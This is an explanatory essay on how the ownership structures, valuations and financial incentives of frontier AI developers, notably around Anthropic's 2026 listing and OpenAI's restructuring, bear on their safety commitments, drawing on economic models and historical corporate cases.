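# How financial stakes shape the governance of AI companies, and how funders can judge their commitments

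## What do AI developers and their owners stand to gain?

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Two of the five began with a declared public mission. Sam Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 so that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) would benefit all of humanity. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

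Both companies have since made many commitments, which are public statements about what they will or will not do, such as testing a model before release or holding back one that is too dangerous. Both have also become enormously valuable. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. The people who make the commitments may now gain a great deal by breaking some of them. That is a problem for regulators and for funders, meaning grant-makers, donors and mission-minded investors who give money partly for the public good. How far to trust a promise depends partly on what keeping it would cost its maker, so it helps to know how much money is involved and who controls the companies.

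### Shares, votes and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, where the owners elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A company can separate the claim from the vote by issuing several classes of share. Google and Meta gave their founders shares with ten votes each and sold shares with one vote or none to the public.

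Anthropic has five classes of stock, according to Financial Express's report on the company's revised prospectus. Class A shares, which anyone can now buy, carry an economic interest and one vote each. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry the same economic interest but no ordinary vote. The other three classes carry voting rights but no economic interest. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, a single Class T share lets a body of trustees elect most of the board, and Class E shares give employees a say on a few special questions.

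Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally on someone else's behalf. In an ordinary American company, they owe it to the corporation and its shareholders, so directors who give up profit to protect outsiders need some explanation of how the company will benefit in the long run. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. It may own a business and earn a large surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus out to owners.

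A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. The law does not specify how much weight each consideration should get. Directors can therefore give up profit for the mission with less fear of a lawsuit, but they can also conclude every year that growth serves the mission best.

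### Who owns and who controls

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft held 27% after the deal, a stake then worth about $135 billion, Fortune reported. The Foundation holds 26% and can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). New investors bought stakes in 2026, so both percentages have probably shrunk.

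The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do, but all of their stock is non-voting, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The figures for Google and Meta below are rounded and date from 2025.

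| Developer | Economic stake | Voting power | Right to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, staff and other investors the rest (October 2025) | No shareholder has a majority by size of stake | OpenAI Foundation, for every seat |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, the seven founders about 10% together | Founders 50.1% through the Class F share, plus their own Class A votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; shareholders, and so in practice the founders, for three |
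| Google (Alphabet) | Mostly outside shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin a small minority | Page and Brin, just over half together | Shareholders, and so in practice Page and Brin |
| Meta | Mostly outside shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg, about 60% | Shareholders, and so in practice Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk the largest holder; the public since June 2026 | Musk, a majority | Shareholders, and so in practice Musk |

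At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the people who choose most of the board own a minority of the equity or none of it. Google, Meta and SpaceX leave control with their founders. OpenAI and Anthropic each add a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Anthropic's seven founders also have more votes than the headline 50.1%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own Class A shares at about 1.6% of the total, which brings the seven to roughly 61% when they vote together.

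### The sums

Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Published valuations range from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because people count the shares differently. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* uses the first day's closing price of $97.17 and gives $1.3 trillion for the shares already in issue and $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" count. The fully diluted count adds the shares that options and convertible notes could create. By 3 December the price was about $120, 45% above the $83 offer price.

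OpenAI has not yet listed, but in June 2026 it announced a confidential filing for a listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*. Its last completed funding round, in March, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that on 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still trying to close a round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had sought in September. Alphabet was worth more, at $3.49 trillion in mid-November, but AI models are only one of its businesses.

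Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to the filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

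The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies make on its behalf and OpenAI doesn't, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. Investors who tried to restate OpenAI's September figure on Anthropic's basis got about $70 billion, compared with Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of that month.

Neither company earns much profit yet. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported first-half loss of some $80 billion is mostly an accounting charge, taken because its convertible notes grew more expensive as the company's value rose. At the close of the first day of trading, its fully diluted valuation was about 22 times annualised revenue. Nearly all of the wealth therefore depends on future growth, so anything that slows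 growth, including a long safety pause, immediately reduces that wealth.

Contracts for computing power add to the pressure. Anthropic has promised to pay more than $70 billion over the next twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and about as much again by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The next year's payments are close to its annualised revenue in October. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computing power, so it would still have to pay if it withheld a model.

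Anthropic, though, had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised $107 billion more in November, which would cover a delay of many months. OpenAI is more exposed to a delay. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, held about $130 billion at the end of September, and loses far more money than Anthropic does. Moving quickly would also help OpenAI secure $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest in it this year. That $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported.

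Anthropic's listing put a market price on the holdings of its seven founders. Reuters calculated that their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The share counts in the prospectus give a slightly lower figure, about $140 billion. Each founder sold 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth about $280 million, and kept about 240 million shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the early December price. The listing also made thousands of employees millionaires on paper.

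Superstakeholders are people or partners, such as founders and staff, who hold a large claim on an AI company's future profits and whose role goes beyond that of an outside shareholder. An outside shareholder can only sell or complain, while superstakeholders write the policies, train the models and decide when to release them.

Amazon and Google are also superstakeholders, and they gain as both shareholders and suppliers. Their Anthropic shares were worth around $160 billion and $150 billion respectively at the offer price, and Anthropic has contracted to buy $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $111 billion from Google. (The contract figures are from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.) Google also competes with Anthropic, so it profits to some degree whichever of the two leads.

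Even an organization charged with protecting an AI company's mission can gain financially from the company's success. The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, held an interest in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation's capacity for charity rises and falls with the company's value.

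### Wealth and power

The leaders of AI companies may not be motivated by money. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep the pledge, each would still have nearly $6 billion at the early December price, but most of their financial motive would be gone.

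But the pledge does not cover the Class F share. The founders arranged to hold that share even though it pays nothing and cannot make them richer. People also want control for reasons other than money, and a frontier developer may offer an unusual amount of it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If recursive self-improvement works, a small lead could grow into a large one. Those in charge of the leading company would then decide who may use the strongest systems and for what, and governments might have to bargain with them.

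Someone who would happily give away every dollar might still want to be in that position, perhaps for the decent reason that they believe they would use it better than the next person. Indifference to money is therefore weak evidence that someone isn't acting out of self-interest. The founders' charity would itself be a form of influence, since 80% of their holdings is worth about $160 billion at the same price, close to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's entire stake. Self-interested behaviour, then, means choosing what benefits the organisation or its insiders, whether in money or in power, when this conflicts with the stated mission or the public good.

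### Three hypotheses

There are three competing explanations for how AI developers behave. The self-interest hypothesis is that a company's public mission mainly helps it recruit staff, win customers and keep regulators at a distance. If so, the company would make commitments that are vague or cost little at the time, and drop them once they began to cost money. Insiders would give trustees and outside evaluators titles and access, but keep control of the important decisions.

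The drift hypothesis assumes that the founders meant what they said. It predicts that a company will make specific and sometimes expensive commitments early on, then gradually loosen them. Each change will have a respectable reason, such as a rival's launch or the need for capital, but nearly all the changes will weaken the commitments. The hypothesis also predicts that staff who joined for the mission will object and that some will leave.

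If the developers instead sincerely put the mission first, we would expect them to sometimes voluntarily give up revenue, speed or control that their rivals keep. We would also expect their policies to tighten at times as well as loosen. The strongest evidence would be a company giving an enforcement power to someone it cannot dismiss, and then obeying when that person uses it.

A single act, such as OpenAI's delayed listing, seldom shows which of the three hypotheses is right. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, the New York Times reported in June that bankers had warned of volatile markets and that Altman had called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". Altman himself said, according to Business Today, that the company had delayed to address safety concerns. Both explanations could be true, and the delay is consistent with all three hypotheses.

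Anthropic's Class F share is just as ambiguous, because it entrenches the founders but also protects them from shareholders who might press for faster releases. A model launch brings in revenue and also keeps a safety-minded company among the leading developers, where it may have some influence on the others. A developer that rewrites a safety policy may be weakening its commitment, or may have found that the old rule did not work.

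A company's motives are hardest to judge when it believes that staying ahead is part of its mission. As Mowshowitz interprets its position, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A self-interested company would take that position, but so would a sincere one that expected a more careless competitor to take the lead if it paused alone. Telling which description fits Anthropic would require seeing what it does when an industry-wide slowdown is actually possible and would end its lead.

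Different hypotheses may also fit different people at the same company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Some founders may mean everything they say while others have drifted, and what the company does will depend on which group has enough votes.

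## Why might a developer with good intentions still put its own interests first?

A company may take risks that the public would refuse even if everyone who works there is sincere. It may be legally liable for only a small part of the harm it could do. Rivals may make caution seem pointless. Pay may be tied to results that are easy to measure, and people who object may leave. The strength of each pressure depends on the circumstances.

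### Harm that exceeds a company's worth

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) works out how this limit affects safety, using the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Lawyers call such a person judgment proof.

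In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care *x*, which costs *x* and lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises *x + p(x)h*. But a risk-neutral party whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, because it can lose at most *y*. Care saves it less, so it takes less care, and with very few assets it takes none. It will also take up some activities that do more expected harm than good.

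Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $30 billion by launching a model early, but doing so would add a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected public loss is $100 billion. The company can lose only its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. On average, launching early leaves the company $20 billion better off and, if the $30 billion is the whole benefit, leaves society as a whole $70 billion worse off. The company gains from launching early as long as the added risk is below 3%, while society gains only if it is below 0.3%.

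Victims of such an accident could not collect the $1 trillion, because most of a frontier developer's value comes from expected future profit, and that value would vanish after the accident. Fear of losing it may deter shareholders, but victims would be left with only the developer's cash and the proceeds from selling its computer chips and other assets.

The problem shrinks if courts make a company pay only when it was careless. A company that takes due care then owes nothing, whereas under a stricter rule due care only makes liability less likely. Suppose the risk of a $1 trillion harm is 3% after a careful delay and 4% after an early launch. If the company must pay regardless of fault, delay saves it 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is less than the $30 billion it would give up by waiting. If it pays only for carelessness, delay saves it 4% of $1 trillion, or $40 billion, so it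 will wait. This depends on courts being able to determine what due care required for a technology that nobody had released before.

The cap on losses matters much less for smaller disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta easily could. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to, but he used valuations of $300 billion and $60 billion, and both companies have since raised far more than $20 billion. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He concluded that other pressures distort their choices more. To his credit, Trout reached this conclusion even though he works for a company that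 insures AI and it weakens the standard case for compulsory insurance.

No developer could pay for a $10 trillion loss, and the entire American property and casualty insurance industry has a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion. Governments can still require some insurance, or a minimum level of assets, before a company starts a dangerous activity. But Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety only when insurers can see how careful their customers are.

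A sincere developer would count the full $100 billion of expected public loss, regardless of how much the courts could make it pay. It might still launch early if it expected a rival to launch a month later.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

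A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's predictions come from its Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse/μ*. But its AI is also riskier by *ε* in the *1/n* of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε/n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of *s = μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is *1 − μ/(en)*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. This risk rises with more rivals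 and more enmity, and falls with a higher *μ*, because skimping on safety seldom changes who wins when teams differ a lot in skill.

The formulas are longer when teams know more. The table gives the risks calculated from them when enmity is total (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2. This value of *μ* means that the most skilled team possible gains twice as much from its skill as it could from dropping every precaution.

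| What each team knows about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead permits very little safety.

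In some cases, though, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, two teams run a 42% risk when they know each other's capabilities and a 56% risk when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

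These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one prize, one round and no regulator, and it treats every precaution as a delay. It does fit the AI industry in one respect, since developers publish test scores for their new AI systems and so know a good deal about one another's capability. But the model gives no reason to keep safety practices secret, because the harm in it comes from developers knowing about one another's capability.

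A developer with good intentions can still feel enmity toward its rivals. If it fears what a rival would do with powerful AI, it will rate the rival's success far below its own, and may race harder than a developer that thinks its rivals are decent people. Trout adds that young companies are spending their cash quickly, so falling behind looks like a more immediate threat to their survival than a rare accident.

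Even if every developer were purely altruistic, a problem called the unilateralist's curse would remain. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. Real developers share methods and evidence, so their errors overlap and the chance would rise less than this.

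### Goals that are easy to measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for effort, tying pay more closely to the measured ones leads workers to put less effort into the rest, so a flat salary is sometimes the best contract. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get better results but worse teaching of everything the tests leave out.

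A frontier developer can count its revenue, users and test scores every week, but not the disasters it prevented. A year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the company was careful or lucky. Yet its staff hold shares, so their pay, unlike a flat salary, rises and falls with the company's value.

Published research shows faint signs of this effect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about better ways of learning from human feedback, which can also make chatbots more helpful. None was about how to control a model that its developer cannot trust, or about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. But 24% were about interpretability (the attempt to understand what happens inside a model),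 which has less obvious commercial value. The companies may also have done other work that they did not publish.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of AI companies' safety and reliability papers up to March 2025 covered high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. The paper attributes this to commercial incentives, but the figure for leading universities was 6%, so those incentives cannot explain most of the neglect.

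Companies can try to measure safety, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. That makes safety easier to reward, but also encourages people to work on passing the test.

### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Shares affect who controls a company as well as what its staff work on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who called a company's loss of social purpose "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a listed company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but each has so few votes that refusing to sell will not change the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and pollute first. Many directors also believe, wrongly, that the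 law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares.

The usual way to stop a company from putting profit first is to take power away from shareholders and give it to a protected board or a controlling owner, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift* argues that this guards against the wrong people. A young AI company needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power, but it doesn't earn enough to pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business with uncertain prospects. So it pays in shares, and its employees and suppliers become "superstakeholders", who own part of the company as well as working for it or supplying it.

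Employees who receive only a salary, and suppliers waiting for payment, usually want a company to be stable. Owning shares changes their interests, because a risky strategy can make them rich. AI engineers also have little to fear if the strategy fails, since other companies would hire them at once. Employees and suppliers who own shares, or "superstakeholders", want what profit-seeking shareholders want, but they have far more leverage because they could halt the company by resigning together or cutting off its servers. Even a board with full legal authority may then have to give way, as OpenAI's did after the staff revolt of November 2023.

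*Amoral Drift* offers this account of OpenAI as speculation. Employees may have revolted out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought dismissing him was bad for the mission. Whatever their motives, engineers can refuse to work for a company even if its board was appointed as its founding documents require.

Anthropic's listing has changed the incentives since the chapter appeared. Once staff can sell their shares, they depend less on the company and can more easily afford to object or resign. But a daily share price also lets them see how much money each delay costs them. The hostile takeover that Hart and Zingales describe is still nearly impossible, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together choose the board.

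The chapter considers two remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over, for example, three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and a danger that took a decade to appear would not affect anyone's pay. Alternatively, lenders who care about the mission could provide cash, so the company would not have to pay in shares. Lenders would forgive some of these loans if the company met its social goals, and others would turn into shares if it abandoned them. Funders could make such loans, but probably not on the scale of a frontier developer's computing bills.

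### Convenient beliefs

People can also come to believe what suits their employer. Motivated reasoning is the habit of accepting welcome conclusions easily and demanding proof of unwelcome ones. This is easier to do when the answer is uncertain, and informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. An engineer who would lose a fortune in a long pause can therefore find respectable reasons to think the pause is unnecessary.

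Meanwhile, employees who doubt the company's strategy leave. Imagine a company of 100 people, 40 of whom are doubters. If 30% of the doubters resign each year and the company replaces them with people who agree with the strategy, about 14 doubters are left after three years. The company has become much more confident even though nobody has changed their mind. Founders are also more optimistic to begin with, because optimists are more likely to start AI companies. Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's problems.

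This sorting can also make a company more cautious. The researchers who left OpenAI over safety and started Anthropic presumably made OpenAI less cautious and Anthropic cautious from the start. Also, people who resign over a strategy are sometimes wrong about it.

### Staying at the frontier to make it safe

Motivated reasoning is especially hard to spot in an argument that may be right. A safety-minded developer can argue that it must stay at the frontier to make AI safe. On this view, powerful AI is coming anyway, and if careful companies drop out, careless ones will build it. A leading company can also study the most dangerous models, set standards that others copy and get governments to listen.

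An extension of the race model shows how much this argument can justify. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance. Each is equally likely to win, and the careful developer does not mind which one wins. The chance of a safe outcome is then 90%. By relaxing its precautions, the careful developer could raise its chance of winning to 60%. If this lowers its own AI's chance of being safe to 94%, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 90.4%. If it lowers it to 92%, the chance of a safe outcome falls to 89.2%. Even with the smaller drop to 94%, the chance of a safe outcome falls to 89.6% if the rival responds by relaxing its own precautions and its AI's chance of being safe drops to 83%.

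So the argument can justify small concessions that gain a lot of ground and do not provoke rivals. But a developer cannot measure well how large a concession is, how much ground it gains, or how much it provokes rivals, so it can easily believe that its latest concession was justified.

When the argument is a rationalisation, it justifies hurrying whether the company is behind and wants to catch up or ahead and wants to protect its lead. A developer that sincerely believed the argument would slow down as its lead grew, as the leader does in the race model when everyone's capability is known. It would say in advance what evidence would make it stop. It would use its access to the strongest models for safety research that nobody else could do, and share the results with competitors. It would also support rules that bind everyone, even if it lost first place as a result. Announcing all this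 is easy, but outsiders can check over several years whether the company did it.

### What pulls the other way

Self-interest often favours safety. Businesses are slow to give important work to a model that makes things up, so a developer that fixed this would have a large advantage over its rivals, as Trout argues. Competition should therefore reduce frequent failures that annoy paying customers. It does much less to prevent rare disasters, especially those that harm people who never bought the product.

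Delaney and colleagues think a reputation for safety probably helps a company recruit the best people and win customers. Some safety research also prepares a company for regulation, and some improves the product. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots more helpful.

Companies share part of their reputation with the rest of their industry. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the owners of every American plant, who then set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. A careless AI developer keeps all the profit from cutting corners, but its competitors bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation if something goes wrong.

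Staff can use the same leverage to defend the mission as to protect the value of their shares, and they often care about both. Engineers whom a company cannot replace could threaten to resign over a reckless launch. Delaney and colleagues note that the desire to reduce large-scale risks was an important reason for founding all three companies they studied, and that such values may produce more safety research than commercial incentives would. They also warn that the companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow.

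In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why nonprofits do well where buyers cannot check what they are getting. Someone who pays an organisation to feed people in a distant country cannot see whether the food arrives. The owners of a for-profit business could skimp on the food and keep the money they saved. A nonprofit has no owners to enrich, so its managers have less reason to cheat and donors can trust it more.

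The safety of a frontier model is just as hard for outsiders to check, which is a good argument for the nonprofit form OpenAI chose in 2015. But Hansmann's donors can reward an honest organisation with money. Most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not the developer's customers, so they cannot reward it for being careful. The ban on paying out profits is also much weaker when a nonprofit controls a company that gives shares to its staff and investors.

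## How have other powerful companies and industries behaved?

Companies in other industries have faced similar pressures, and a few held more power than any AI developer does today. Some broke their promises for decades, while others gave away things they could have sold. Their histories help explain how promises fail or survive, but studies that compare many companies, which are rarer, are needed to show how often promises fail.

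### When profit won

The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, so a company that answered to shareholders in London came to rule at least 20 million people. Robert Clive, its governor, made employees sign a promise to refuse valuable gifts from Indian rulers. But their salaries were low, and they could grow rich by trading on their own account. Clive himself set up a salt monopoly that shared its profits among senior officials. By 1767, shareholders in London had voted to double their dividend.

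When the rains failed in 1769, the company kept collecting the land tax through the famine that followed, and raised it by 10% for the next year. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that revenue in 1771 had exceeded that of 1768 because the collectors had kept it up by force. News of the famine caused outrage in Britain, but Parliament got its chance to intervene when the company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a loan. Parliament imposed some controls in 1773 and a supervisory board in 1784. The British government took over the company's territory in 1858, after a rebellion.

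John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it refined some 90% of American oil. The company was efficient, and lamp oil became much cheaper. It also used its size to demand secret discounts from the railways, which had a legal duty to treat all their customers alike. At times it even demanded a payment on the oil that its competitors shipped. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust that tied its businesses together, but the owners regrouped under a friendlier law in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911.

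The break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer, because shares in the companies it created rose sharply. He gave away about $540 million in his lifetime, but when he asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, critics objected to the power it would give him. He had to get a charter from New York State instead.

In January 1954 the leading American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, and tobacco shares had fallen. The companies promised to put people's health above every other business consideration, pay for research and cooperate with public health officials. Over the following decades their scientists and lawyers privately acknowledged that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, while the companies told the public that the science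 was unsettled.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had broken American racketeering law through a fraud that lasted half a century. But an appeals court had already barred the government from recovering $280 billion of past profits, so the main penalty was an order to publish corrections, which did not appear until 2017. A 1998 settlement with 46 states cost the companies far more, about $206 billion over 25 years, although they passed much of that on to smokers through higher prices.

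Exxon, the largest descendant of Standard Oil, studied global warming early and well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method, and they were at least as good as those from independent academic and government models. But in public the company exaggerated the uncertainty and criticised climate models, Supran said in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). It had a clear incentive to do so, because strict limits on emissions would have left some of its oil and gas in the ground.

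ExxonMobil denies that it misled people. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of deceiving investors about how it accounted for the costs of climate change, which is a narrower question. The Rockefeller Family Fund, set up by descendants of Standard Oil's founder, paid for part of the research by Supran and colleagues. However, anyone can check the old forecasts against recorded temperatures. The bigger limitation is that the study measures what the company's scientists predicted, which may differ from what its executives believed. Nothing stopped Exxon as abruptly as the courts stopped Standard Oil. Exxon acknowledged the risk more openly from about 2007, and many American states and cities have since sued it.

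When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission, which had to approve the deal, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users with their Facebook accounts. Matching them would be valuable to a company that sells targeted advertising. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities, and the Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that this was possible. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. In 2017 the Commission fined it €110 million but let the approval stand. The fine was less than 1% of the $19 billion price of WhatsApp and equal to about four days of Facebook's profit. Brian Acton, one of WhatsApp's founders, left Facebook in 2017 after disagreements over advertising and gave up shares worth about $850 million.

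### When companies held back

In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to give away ivermectin, for as long as necessary, to everyone who needed it for river blindness, a parasitic disease found mainly in Africa. It has kept the promise for almost four decades and supplied billions of treatments. Merck gave up few sales, because the patients could not have paid and it had looked for a government or aid agency that would and found none. It did have to pay to make and ship the tablets, but it was already earning large sums from ivermectin as a medicine for animals, and the gift won it admiration that probably helped it recruit scientists.

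Merck behaved less well when a major product was at stake. A trial in 2000 raised concerns that its painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, but Merck kept selling the drug until 2004, when it withdrew it after another trial confirmed the danger. The company later paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, without admitting fault.

Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let its competitors use the patent for free. Volvo could have earned a royalty on nearly every car in the world, but a fee might have brought in little because other manufacturers were slow to want the belt. Volvo also built its brand on safety. Even with the patent shared, it took laws to get most people to wear a belt, starting with one in the Australian state of Victoria in 1970.

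DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont told Congress that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It then spent years disputing the evidence and opposing regulation, and cut back its research on substitutes when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and governments agreed on them in the Montreal Protocol the following year. In early March 1988 its chief executive still told senators that the science did not justify going further. A few weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated areas, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

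DuPont kept its promise 14 years after making it, when CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales. It was also well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, and the new treaty would require its rivals to cut back too. Unlike DuPont, Merck or Volvo, a frontier developer that paused alone would be giving up its main product while its competitors kept selling theirs.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

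The five bad companies and three better ones are not a representative sample, because writers choose memorable cases, and a scandal is easier to remember than a decision not to cause one. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a conflict between profit and the public good, and 100 of them behave badly. If half of the bad decisions become public but only 1% of the good ones do, the public will know of 50 scandals and 9 cases of restraint. Someone who judged from those cases would think that about 85% of companies behave badly, when the true figure is 10%.

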